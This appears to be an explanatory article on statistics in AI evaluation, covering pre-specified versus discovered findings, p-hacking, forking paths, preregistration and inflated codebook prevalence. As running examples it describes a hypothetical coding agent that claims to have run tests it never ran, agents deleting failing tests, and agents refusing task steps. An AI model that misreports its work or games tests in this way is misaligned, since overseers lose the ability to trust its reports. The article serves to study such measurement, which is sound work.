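# Avoiding post-hoc analysis in AI evaluation: pre-specified and discovered findings

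## What separates a finding specified in advance from one discovered in the data?

Evaluators test an AI system by giving it a task, recording what it does, and scoring the result. Many of these systems are now agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line or a web browser in a loop, choosing each step themselves until they finish or run out of budget. Their records are long, and people who read them notice things that nobody had planned to measure.

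A pre-specified finding answers a question whose hypothesis, measure and analysis the evaluator fixed before seeing the data. A discovered finding starts from a pattern or category that the evaluator first noticed in the data; the older literature calls such findings "exploratory" or "post hoc". In print, both may appear as a percentage with an error bar, and a reader cannot tell them apart from that alone. But the error bar on a discovered finding is less reliable, even when everyone involved has been honest.

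### From an episode to a percentage

An episode is one complete attempt by an AI system at one task. The transcript is the written record of that episode: the instructions, the messages, the model's reasoning where the developer exposes it, the tool calls and whatever the tools returned. Terms for these vary between sources. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt a "trial". *Transect* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing long agent runs, calls the task a "sample" and one attempt at it an "epoch". *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and others, uses "sample" for a single attempt. An experiment that runs 40 tasks ten times each therefore has 400 samples under the guide's definition but 40 under *Transect*'s, so it is worth checking which definition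 a report uses before relying on its sample count.

Before a transcript can be counted, a person or a program has to decide whether it shows the behaviour in question. A human coder can read it and assign a label. A judge, which is a language model given the transcript and written rules, can do the same at scale. Ordinary programs can do some of this work, but their limits soon show. Dubois and colleagues first looked for refusals by searching for the strings "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in varied language, sometimes without any obvious keyword.

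The written rules, called the codebook, consist of definitions of each category, examples, and rulings on borderline cases. For refusals, Dubois and colleagues ended up with four categories. The agent may earnestly try the task, refuse in part but still make meaningful progress, avoid the task without saying so, or refuse persistently and never attempt it. Once the episodes are labelled, the evaluator can compute a prevalence, which is the share of episodes in a stated population that show the behaviour. The population needs to be stated because a prevalence of 5% on these 40 tasks may differ from the prevalence across everything the agent does.

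In a hypothetical evaluation, one coding agent attempts 40 programming tasks ten times each, which gives 400 episodes. Before the first run, the evaluator writes down a single question, "How often does the agent refuse?" She also writes down that an episode counts as a refusal only if the agent refuses persistently and never attempts the task. She finds 20 such episodes, a prevalence of 5%.

While reading, she also notices several transcripts in which the agent's closing message says it ran the tests and they all passed, but the transcript contains no tool call that runs a test. Anthropic similarly distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Our evaluator writes a new category, "claims to have run tests that it did not run", and wants to know how common it is. The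 obvious way to find out is to count the cases in the 400 transcripts she already has.

### What a p-value and an interval guarantee

Take the refusals first, where nothing is wrong. Twenty out of 400 is 5%, and a standard formula puts a 95% confidence interval around it of roughly 3.3% to 7.6%. (The formula treats the episodes as independent. Ten attempts at one task tend to go alike, so an honest interval would be wider.)

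The 95% describes the procedure. If the evaluator repeated the evaluation many times, with 400 fresh episodes each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true refusal rate. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that this is a property of the long run of intervals. Any single interval either contains the true value or does not. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a high proportion of respondents overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

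Suppose the agent's predecessor refused in 3% of episodes on these tasks, and the evaluator had planned to test whether the new agent refuses more. The p-value is the probability of seeing 20 or more refusals in 400 episodes if the true rate were still 3%, which is about 0.02. This does not mean there is a 2% probability that the rate is still 3%, because the calculation assumes that it is. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. If the refusal rate has not changed, a planned test with this threshold will give a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

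Both promises are about repetition, so both require that the evaluator would have asked the same question and counted in the same way whatever the data showed. People seldom state this assumption, but Greenland and colleagues include a version of it among the conditions behind every p-value. Their condition is that intermediate results did not determine which analyses the researcher presented.

Choosing a test after seeing the data can raise the false-alarm rate, even if the evaluator runs only one test. Suppose an evaluation has 40 tasks, half in Python and half in JavaScript, and the language has no effect on refusals. If the evaluator decides beforehand to test whether Python draws more refusals, with a 5% cut-off, she will get a false alarm about 5% of the time. If she first looks at which language has more refusals and then tests whether that language draws more, she will get one about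 10% of the time, 5% for each language, because she would have tested the other language if it had come out ahead. She would still report the result as "p < 0.05".

That is the effect of a single look at two options, and reading 400 transcripts offers far more than two. The evaluator noticed the claimed tests, but in another draw of 400 episodes she might have noticed the agent deleting a failing test, or running the same broken command thirty times, and written a category for that instead. Statistical corrections for multiple comparisons work when the comparisons can be counted. *Preregistration*, a chapter of the textbook *Experimentology*, points out that these corrections have to cover every path the researcher could have taken, and that the researcher may not know afterward what those paths were. Nobody has a list of the categories the evaluator would have invented. A separate, more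 specific problem is that a prevalence she computes from the same episodes that suggested the category tends to be too high.

### P-hacking, HARKing and forking paths

Three names circulate for this family of problems. People use them loosely, but they describe different conduct.

P-hacking means running several analyses and reporting only the ones with favorable p-values. Our evaluator would be p-hacking if she compared refusals by language, by task length and by hour of the day, then published whichever comparison had a p-value below 0.05. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the formal position of the American Statistical Association, says this makes the published p-values "essentially uninterpretable". It adds that the same problem can arise without many formal tests, if a researcher chooses what to present based on the results and doesn't tell the reader.

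HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known, means writing up a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had preceded them (Kerr, 1998, *HARKing*). The evaluator would be HARKing if her report began, "We hypothesised that the agent would claim to have run tests that it had not run." Rubin's *The Costs of HARKing* compares the practice to a Texan who fires at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes, and shows them to his friends as proof of his aim.

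Researchers dispute how much harm HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) does. Kerr presented survey data suggesting that some forms were widespread and that researchers widely disapproved of them. He suspected that the harms outweigh the benefits but conceded that the question was open. Rubin reviewed Kerr's twelve proposed harms and judged that they were misconceived, were wrongly blamed on HARKing, lacked evidence, or ignored the protection that peer review and public data give. Rubin's criticism has some merit, since a hypothesis can be true even if someone thought of it after seeing the data. But that protection is weak when a company keeps the transcripts private. For a prevalence figure, readers also need to know whether the analysis was chosen before or after seeing the data to judge how far to trust the interval.

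The garden of forking paths is the main problem to worry about when reading transcripts, and it involves no misconduct. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write an analysis as T(y; φ), where y is the data, T is the test, and φ is the set of choices behind it: which cases to exclude, how to code them, and which groups to compare. A researcher who settles φ in advance avoids the problem. A researcher who tries many values of φ and reports the best is fishing. The garden of forking paths falls between these two cases and is written T(y; φ(y)). The researcher runs only one analysis, but its details depend on the data, and different data would have led her to a different, equally sensible analysis. Gelman and Loken believe that most researchers do this, and that they truthfully deny fishing when accused of it.

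Gelman and Loken discuss a study by Beall and Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy replied to critics that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accept this. But testing it still involved choices about the analysis. The study combined red and pink, though a result for either colour alone would have fit the theory. It excluded 31% of the women because their answers were too imprecise or unsure. It counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as fertile and compared them with all other days, whereas a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Each choice was defensible, and none would have felt like a choice. The number of possible analyses grows quickly with the number of such choices. *Preregistration* gives the example of five decisions with five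 justifiable options each, which allow 3,125 possible analyses.

Writing a codebook involves many choices like these. Does "I verified the fix" count as a claim to have run tests? What if the agent ran one test out of twelve and reported that all of them passed? What if the test runner crashed? When researchers make these choices with the transcripts open, every answer seems obvious, partly because of what those transcripts happen to contain.

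Choices made after seeing the data can also change the answer to the refusal question. Suppose 14 more episodes show a partial refusal, where the agent declines one step and carries on with the rest. Counting them would raise the prevalence from 5% to 8.5%. The evaluator had written a rule in advance that excludes them, so her figure stays at 5%. If she had written down only the word "refusal" and decided how to count the partial cases after reading them, the question would not really have been pre-specified.

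*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that work with AI systems is especially vulnerable to post-hoc selection. Recruiting human participants is slow and expensive, which discourages researchers from trying one more variant. Running another configuration of an AI experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, though long agent episodes cost more (Dubois and colleagues allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for each). Abandoned configurations need not appear in the paper. But quick, inexpensive runs also make it easier to check a surprising pattern on new data. An evaluator can often just run the agent again, while a psychologist may need a year to collect a new sample.

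### Three statuses for a finding

Because new episodes are obtainable, "discovered" does not have to be the end of the matter. A finding can have one of three statuses.

A finding, such as the 5% refusal rate, is pre-specified if the evaluator fixed the question and the rule for answering it before seeing the data. The confidence interval then has its stated coverage. Outsiders can check that the plan came first if the evaluator preregistered it by publishing a time-stamped record.

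A finding can be discovered in one set of episodes and then confirmed on new ones. The evaluator treats the transcripts she has read as discovery episodes and writes her rule for claimed tests from them. She then stops changing the rule and applies it once to confirmation episodes that nobody has opened. The interval from the new episodes is as good as the one for refusals, because she chose the question before seeing them, even though the idea came from reading earlier transcripts.

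A finding can also be discovered only, as the claimed tests are while the evaluator has just the original 400 episodes. Such a finding is untested, but it may still be true. Gelman and Loken say of the papers they criticise that the claims may be right but the evidence is weaker than stated. They have some sympathy for the researcher who answers that the analysis naturally followed the data, since a paper should report what was found. They reply that this researcher may keep the observation but has to give up the p-value. They also say that having many possible analyses does little harm where real differences and samples are large and measurement error and variation are small. If the agent had claimed tests it never ran in 300 of the 400 episodes, there would be a problem whether or not "I verified the fix" counted as claiming a test. With only 12 such episodes, the finding might depend on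 how that phrase was counted.

A finding's status depends on how it was reached, so one evaluation can contain findings of all three kinds, and the same behaviour can have a different status in different studies. Refusal is the pre-specified question in the invented example. Dubois and colleagues discovered it when they went through low-scoring transcripts to find out why their agent had scored unexpectedly low on a set of cybersecurity challenges, and saw that it was declining key steps as "too dangerous".

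## What should be fixed before an evaluation is run, and does fixing it help?

The evaluator in the coding example fixed one question and one definition before her first run, and the definition kept her refusal rate from varying between 5% and 8.5%. But she had not written down which version of the agent she would run, what its instructions would say, how many tokens it could use, or how she would handle an episode that crashed. Any of these choices can change the refusal rate, and until she fixes them, she can make them after seeing which way they change it.

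### Choices that can move a result

Vaccaro lists about thirty such choices in experiments on AI agents. Some concern the system: the model and its version, the tools, the temperature (how random the model's choice of each word is), and the budget of tokens or turns. The budget matters because an agent with more turns may adopt a different strategy. Others concern the tasks and the prompt, where a small change in wording can greatly change the output. The rest arise once outputs exist: whether to retry a failed response, which episodes to exclude, how to treat refusals, and which metric to report.

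The late choices can matter more than they seem to. Suppose the agent solves the task in 240 of the 400 episodes, a success rate of 60%. If the evaluator drops the 20 refusals, reasoning that an agent that never tried cannot have failed, the rate becomes 240 out of 380, or 63%. If she reruns each refusal once and keeps the second attempt, and the agent cooperates in half of the reruns, the refusal rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. The new agent then seems to refuse less often than its predecessor, which refused 3% of the time. Each rule suits some purpose (a company whose product retries automatically might well want the second one), but choosing one after seeing the results is a problem.

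Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how quickly this kind of freedom adds up. They generated thousands of imaginary experiments from random numbers, so that no treatment had any effect and every significant result was a false alarm. Starting from a single planned test, with its 5% rate, they gave the analyst one liberty at a time:

| Liberty | False alarms at p < 0.05 |
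|---|---|
| Choose between two correlated outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten observations per group if the first twenty give no significant result | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and drop one if that helps | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

An AI evaluator can score success in two ways, run another hundred episodes when the first four hundred are inconclusive, adjust for task length, and leave out one of three prompts. A colleague wouldn't consider any of these choices cheating, but an evaluator free to make all four would find a statistically significant result in most evaluations where there was no real effect.

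Vaccaro ran a comparable exercise on real language models, testing for anchoring, the tendency to make estimates closer to a number one has just seen. For example, people first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres usually guess a greater length than people asked about 500. Vaccaro tested every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. For each, she computed an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when the estimate moves towards it. In people, the index is typically between 0.3 and 0.6.

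The results ranged from clearly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or reverse anchoring, each with a defensible design. She could even have reported human-like anchoring "across three models from different families", which would sound like a robustness check even if she had picked those three because they agreed.

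Simmons and colleagues could count false alarms in their simulation because they knew that the true effect was zero. Vaccaro did not know the true effect in hers, and there may be no single one, since some models may really be more susceptible than others. Her range therefore mixes chance with real differences between specifications and gives no error rate. It still shows that a reader learns little from one specification without knowing how the researcher chose it.

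### What goes into a plan

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template with fields for choices specific to AI agents. The first group of fields covers the system. Researchers give the exact model identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of "GPT-4", along with the sampling settings, token and time limits, and number of retries. If they use a model through a provider's interface, they add the date of access, because providers may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. If they can download the model's weights, they identify the exact file and any compression of the weights. They also include every prompt word for word, with any examples it contains, and the source of any documents the system retrieves.

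The researcher should also report how many prompts she tried during piloting, which models she tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one isn't necessarily wrong, since prompts need development. But she may have kept the one that produced the pattern she expected, and readers can only allow for that if she tells them.

The researcher then separates the analyses that test a hypothesis from those that search for new ones. For each hypothesis test, she names the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, such as a significance threshold or a minimum effect. She states how she will handle malformed, filtered or refused responses. If a judge does the scoring, she also fixes in advance its prompt and version and a procedure for handling disagreements.

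A researcher who wants to show that a result holds across prompts, models or temperatures lists all of them beforehand, in fields set aside for robustness claims, and reports all of them afterwards. A result that holds on three models named in advance is much better evidence of robustness than one tested on six models and reported only for the three where it held.

Some designs cannot be complete at the start, because the researcher needs a first batch of data to set the difficulty or the sample size. For these, Vaccaro allows a staged registration, which includes the rules for changing the plan. In Vaccaro's example, the researcher commits before the pilot to adding 500 tokens of context if accuracy is below 20%, and to drawing harder items from a reserve set if it is above 90%. Finally, the researcher states which outputs and code she will share, and attests that data collection has not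 begun.

A post on Data Colada, the research-methods blog run by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, argues for a shorter form that contains only what helps a reader tell confirmatory analyses from exploratory ones. That seems a good test for what to include. By that test, the form should include the model version, the retry rule and the prompt, because changing any of them after seeing the results can produce a spurious finding, but it can leave out the address of the code repository.

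For the refusal question, a plan that passes the test fits on a page:

| Item | What the evaluator writes |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the agent refuse more often than its predecessor, which refused in 3% of episodes on these tasks? |
| System | Model version, system prompt, tools, temperature and token limit, all in one saved file |
| Episodes | 40 named tasks, ten attempts each, and no extra attempts once anyone has seen a result |
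| Outcome | Share of episodes in which the agent refuses persistently and never attempts the task; partial refusals appear separately |
| Retries and exclusions | Rerun an episode once if the test machine fails before the agent's first action; never rerun a refusal; keep episodes that run out of tokens |
| Analysis | Prevalence with a 95% interval, and a one-sided test against 3% at the 0.05 level, both allowing for similarity between attempts at one task |
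| Pilot | Three system prompts tried on five tasks outside the 40; the second kept because the agent found its tools most reliably |
| Staged rule | If more than 10% of pilot episodes run out of tokens, double the limit before the main run |
| Everything else | Exploratory, including any category that someone first notices while reading |

The analysis line determines the result. The earlier p-value of about 0.02 treats the 400 episodes as independent. If two attempts at the same task instead have a correlation of 0.2, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, so the 400 episodes carry about as much information as 143 independent ones. The same 5% then gives a p-value of roughly 0.1. An evaluator who had not specified the method in advance could have given a plausible reason for either analysis.

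The claimed tests fall under "everything else" in this evaluation, and she can list them separately in the plan for the next one.

### How to make a freeze hold

A plan offers little protection against post-hoc analysis if its author can edit it without anyone noticing. Several recent preprints on AI systems use software to prevent such edits, and their procedures are worth copying whatever one thinks of their results.

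The basic tool is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file will in practice change the hash, so a reader with the published hash can check that a plan is the one the researchers froze. A hash does not prove when they wrote the plan. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for changes of persona in long coding sessions, publishes hashes for its fifteen planning documents and acknowledges that the dates in those documents are its evidence that the plans came first. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) also discloses that the time of its freeze appears only in a private repository.

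To show the order of events, researchers need timestamps that they do not control. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) pushed its frozen record to a public repository before the first call to the models under study, so the hosting company's activity log dates each step. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) sealed its plan with outside timestamping services before generating the random numbers that would assign items to conditions, so nobody could have shaped the plan around the assignment.

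Software can also stop a run if the frozen record has changed. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, the experiment program checks the frozen record and the code before each stage and stops if they do not match. In the second phase, it also links each judge's verdict to a hash of the exact text the judge read. In two of the studies in *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), the loading program opens the sealed test data only if the registration is in the repository and unmodified. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) puts the held-out cases, the predictions and a numerical pass mark for each confirmatory prediction into the same frozen version, so that nobody can swap the cases later. These checks are good at catching accidents and moments of weakness, but someone who controls the code can delete them, so the outside timestamp matters more.

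Longer projects need to add things after the first freeze. In *Gubernaut*, Sharma (2026) tested a controller of Sharma's own design, meant to keep agents calm under provocation, with several models serving as both subjects and judges. Sharma hashed each transcript as soon as the model produced it and locked the criteria before each stage. Adding a fourth model later could add a row and a column to the results table but could not change the earlier cells. This answers the suspicion that a researcher kept adding models until the count looked good. The registered criterion required the controller to win in every cell. It failed to win in one of sixteen, and Sharma reported the criterion as missed.

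Researchers can still amend a registered plan after seeing results. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) froze a system of research agents after a pilot run and registered four further runs. After seeing three of those results, Fujimura amended the registration to count the pilot as a fifth run. The paper discloses this as a deviation, and because the original plan exists, readers can set the pilot aside and look at the four runs originally registered.

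### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

When a language model is the measuring instrument, a timestamped registration cannot show that the researcher chose her prompt before seeing the results. Because the model is always available, she can try prompts on the items she plans to analyse, register the one that gives the answer she wants, and then run it again as if for the first time.

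Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose to close this gap by using a model released after the analysis is registered. The researcher finalizes her procedure using current models, registers it with a rule stating which future models are eligible, and runs the registered analysis on the first eligible model to come out. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a given release qualifies. It can set limits on price or a minimum benchmark score, and it should say how many invalid outputs will disqualify a model, in which case the researcher moves to the next eligible one.

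Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, a model labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. Because the reviews predate widely available chatbots, the true share of AI text was presumably zero, and a configuration counted as a "hack" if it labelled at least 3% as AI. In the other, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. No one had intervened between the days, so the second day should have fewer calories in about half the pairs, and a configuration counted as a hack if it chose the second day in at least 53%. They tested 20 models from four companies with eleven configurations, which varied the prompt, the sampling settings and whether items came singly or in batches.

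They then checked whether the configuration behind each hack also worked on the next model. It failed in 17 of 23 cases in the review task (73.9%, 95% interval 53.5% to 87.5%) and in 32 of 44 in the diary task (72.7%, 95% interval 58.2% to 83.7%). These figures include a prospective test, because Thomas and colleagues registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the preceding model, six failed on Grok 4.20.

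The share of hacks that fail to carry over should be compared with the share expected by chance. In the diary task, 140 of the 184 valid combinations of model and configuration (76%) stayed below the threshold. If successive models' results were unrelated, about 76% of hacks would therefore fail to carry over, close to the 72.7% that Thomas and colleagues observed. Many of these hacks were probably luck, since only two of the 44 reached the 59% that Thomas and colleagues calculate is needed for statistical significance. In the review task, by contrast, 88% of combinations stayed below the threshold but only 73.9% of hacks failed to carry over, so some configurations do seem to affect successive models in the same way.

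This changes how to interpret a result more than it changes the advice. If the result came from luck, testing on fresh items labelled by the same model would show that about as well as testing on a new model. If it came from a prompt that depends on one model's quirks, the new model is the better test. Neither test will help much if several models share the quirk.

Using a newer model would not prevent hacking unless the researcher committed to a configuration in advance. On Grok 4.20, a researcher free to search would have found five configurations that crossed a threshold, two in the review task and three in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also considered a researcher who registers the configuration with the best record so far, and found that the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. With models from a single company it blocked at least half, though the numbers were small.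 When they built real effects into the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as the original model did when measured again. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

The protocol suits claims about language models in general, or claims where a model only does the labelling. It does not suit measuring how often a particular agent refuses, because the next agent's true refusal rate may be different. For that, an evaluator needs new episodes from the same agent.

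### Evidence from psychology and medicine

Psychology and medicine have used registration for longer than AI evaluation has, and researchers in those fields have compared studies with and without it. The widest gap is in *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021), which compares ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, where a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers.

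The gap may have causes other than registration. A registered report also prevents the journal from rejecting a study for null results, and researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt. Scheel and colleagues name less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both as a plausible factor, but their data cannot separate the two.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their outcomes in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov. Publication bias is a weaker explanation here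 because large trials are nearly always published.

Because the registered trials are exactly the later ones, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found that a similar share of trials used a placebo before and after (60% and 64%), so the drop was not simply due to tougher comparison treatments. They had less evidence against the possibility that there were fewer good new heart drugs to test. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the registered one. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half of these trials could have claimed success, not far from the rate before 2000. That does not prove that earlier investigators switched outcomes, but it shows how much switching could have raised the success rate.

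Ordinary preregistration, without advance acceptance by a journal, has a less impressive record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics from the same years. Positive results made up 69% of results in the preregistered studies and 68% in the unregistered ones. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies (0.29 against 0.36 on a correlation scale), but the difference was not statistically significant. More of the preregistered studies included a calculation of the sample size they needed (55% against 23%), and their median sample was nearly twice as large. Vaccaro cites this study as evidence that preregistered work reports smaller effects and more null results, but it did not establish either claim.

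Their null result has limits too. The 99% interval, converted from log-odds, is compatible with a positive rate anywhere from about 55% to 79% in the preregistered group. They also had to measure the groups differently. They matched results to the registered hypotheses in preregistered studies but counted nearly everything in the results section of the others, which may have included weak side results and hidden a difference. People who choose to preregister may also be more careful to begin with, which would bias the comparison in the other direction.

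In *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a review of research linking brain measures to psychological traits, 80.8% of the 26 preregistered studies reported at least one significant association, compared with 97.1% of the 489 others. This suggests a difference between the two groups, but the preregistered group was small and contained all three of the replications in the sample.

One reason preregistration might achieve little is that researchers do not follow their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies that had earned a badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans entirely, and nine deviated without disclosing any of the deviations. A plan does little to restrain researchers if nobody compares it with the paper, which is a reason to use the automatic checks above and to keep a log of deviations.

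The most encouraging study in this literature was retracted in September 2024. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, Protzko and colleagues (2023) had four laboratories discover 16 new effects and then repeat one another's work, using preregistration, large samples and open materials. They reported that 86% of replications succeeded. *Registered report*, a 2023 survey of psychologists' attitudes, cited this as a sign that preregistration and related practices can drastically raise replication rates. When *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper, the journal's concerns included that the team had not preregistered the analyses behind the headline claim, although the article said it had, and had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

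The retraction does not mean that the 16 effects were false. But even without the retraction, the study could not have isolated the effect of preregistration, because all four laboratories used the whole package of practices and there was no comparison group that did not use it.

None of these studies assigned registration at random, so they report associations rather than causal effects. They support fairly well the claim that researchers who can choose the outcome afterwards can often find a favourable one. How much registration reduces this practice probably depends on whether someone checks the plan, and none of the comparisons here gives a reliable estimate of the reduction.

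### Objections to registration

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), economists who used language models as stand-ins for human subjects, argued that registration works for traditional experiments because those are expensive to repeat. When a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they wrote, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that registration has to provide the restraint that expense once did. She points to systematic reviews of published research, where registration has wide support because reanalysis costs almost nothing.

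Horton and colleagues are right that low cost lets sceptics check a result. But rerunning the reported configuration will tend to reproduce the reported result, even if the researcher picked that configuration for its result. To check for this, a sceptic would have to vary the design, and would not know which variations the researcher had already tried.

The worry about piloting is harder to dismiss, because a researcher can try forty prompts, keep the one that works, and register it the next morning. Vaccaro concedes this. Her template requires the pilot history, and she argues that a false entry in a public record is riskier than an omission, but a researcher determined to lie still can. A researcher can also register many plans and mention only the one that succeeded. According to the post on Data Colada, some registries flag suspiciously similar registrations or link those that arrive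 within days of each other. Confirming the result on something that did not exist when the researcher registered, such as new tasks or the next model, gives stronger protection.

Rerunning the same prompt on new episodes is less informative. If one prompt in forty really makes the agent refuse, it will do so again on new attempts at the same tasks, and the resulting interval will be valid for that prompt. The researcher makes a mistake only if she reports that rate as the agent's refusal rate in general. For the same reason, critics object that any single registered configuration is arbitrary. To address this, Vaccaro proposes registering a set of models, prompts and settings, along with the rule for combining the results.

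Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, raise a more basic objection. They argue that a statistical test can only be as informative as the link between the theory and the statistical model that represents it. Where that link is weak, preregistration would be redundant at best, because fixing the analysis in advance does not strengthen the link and there is little reason to expect it to lead researchers to better theories.

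Critics of preregistration are right that a plan can lock in a bad measure. An evaluator who registered a search for the word "sorry" as her definition of refusal would get a valid confidence interval around a meaningless number. But estimating how often a behavior occurs requires less theory than explaining it. The behavior has some frequency in the tasks tested whether or not anyone knows why it happens, and choosing the counting rule after seeing the counts will still distort the estimate. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat registration as a mark of quality, but a much weaker reason not to use it to prevent that distortion. Maziarz takes a similar middle position in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, arguing that registration makes p-hacking somewhat harder but leaves in place the incentives that reward it.

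The last objection is that machine learning researchers already publish their code, which anyone can rerun. Vaccaro agrees that they should publish it, and her template includes it. Published code lets a reader reproduce the reported analysis, but the repository usually leaves out the prompts, models and parsing rules that the researchers tried and abandoned. To find out how much the result depends on those choices, a reader would have to repeat the search and pay for it. A reviewer with a deadline is unlikely to do that, whereas researchers can write down what they try as they go.

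## Why does a codebook built and tested on the same episodes inflate prevalence?

The evaluator has 400 transcripts and a category, claimed tests, that she wrote from them. If she counts the cases in those same transcripts, her percentage will tend to be too high. Which categories she writes down depends partly on luck, and she broadens her definitions to fit the cases she sees. Reading mainly failed episodes, as many people do, also distorts the figure. These errors can occur together, but they differ in size, and counting in new episodes corrects only some of them.

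### Categories that were common by luck

Suppose an agent has 20 bad habits, each with a 5% chance of appearing in any episode, independently of the others. An evaluator who doesn't know the habits or their rates reads 100 independent episodes. On average, a habit appears in five of them, but by chance some will appear in two and others in eight or nine. She is most likely to write categories for the habits she sees most often.

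The binomial distribution gives the count she should expect for the most frequent habit. Let F(k) be the probability that a particular habit appears in at most k of the 100 episodes. The probability that all 20 habits stay at or below k is F(k)²⁰, and the expected count for the most frequent one is the sum of 1 − F(k)²⁰ over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which comes to 9.4. She should therefore expect to report a prevalence of about 9.4%, nearly twice the true rate. If she then looks for the same habit in 100 new episodes, she should expect to find it in five.

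The confidence interval does little to reveal the inflation. By the formula used earlier for refusals, ten cases in 100 give a 95% interval of 5.5% to 17.4%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. The most frequent habit reaches ten cases or more in about 44% of samples, so her interval misses the true rate that often instead of the intended 5% of the time.

The size of the error depends on how many categories were in the running and how many episodes she read:

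| Habits, each truly at 5% | Episodes read | Expected share for the most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 100 | 11.2% |
| 20 | 400 | 7.1% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 5.9% |

Unfortunately she cannot use such a table to correct her figure, because nobody knows how many categories she might have written.

A cut-off has much the same effect as reporting only the most frequent category, which few evaluators do. If the evaluator includes every habit seen in at least eight of the 100 episodes, two or three of the 20 will usually qualify, and their average observed rate will be 8.9%. The codebook leaves out habits that happened to come up less often than usual, so their low rates don't offset the high ones in the average.

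Some real codebooks favor categories that are frequent in the episodes used to build them. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied groups of language models that debate a question before answering it. They built their categories from 3,211 failed debates, adding categories where enough unexplained cases clustered together. They judged the finished set partly by how many of its categories covered at least 5% of the debates, then reported how common each category was in the same debates.

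Luck probably had little effect on these figures, because the sample is so large. If the 3,211 debates were independent, a category with a true rate of 5% would usually have a measured rate between about 4.2% and 5.8%. The real margin is wider, because Pitre and colleagues gave the same questions to teams of different sizes and kinds. Even so, selection alone is unlikely to have doubled any of their figures.

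### Definitions that grow around the cases already seen

In the coding evaluation, 12 of the 400 episodes (3%) are clear cases, in which the agent says that all tests passed but ran none. In other episodes it says "I verified the fix" or "everything works as expected now". Each time the evaluator finds a phrase she thinks belongs, she adds a clause to the definition.

Say the agent has 30 such borderline phrasings, and each occurs in 0.1% of episodes. About ten of them will turn up in her 400 transcripts, in about 12 episodes altogether. She writes a clause for each of the ten, and her count rises from 12 episodes to 24, or 6% of the transcripts.

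She then freezes the codebook and reads 400 new episodes. She should again find about 12 clear cases, but the ten phrasings her clauses cover should now account for only four episodes (10 × 0.1% × 400), so the total should fall to about 16, or 4%. Each clause matched at least one old episode because she wrote it for that episode, but most of the clauses will match none of the new ones.

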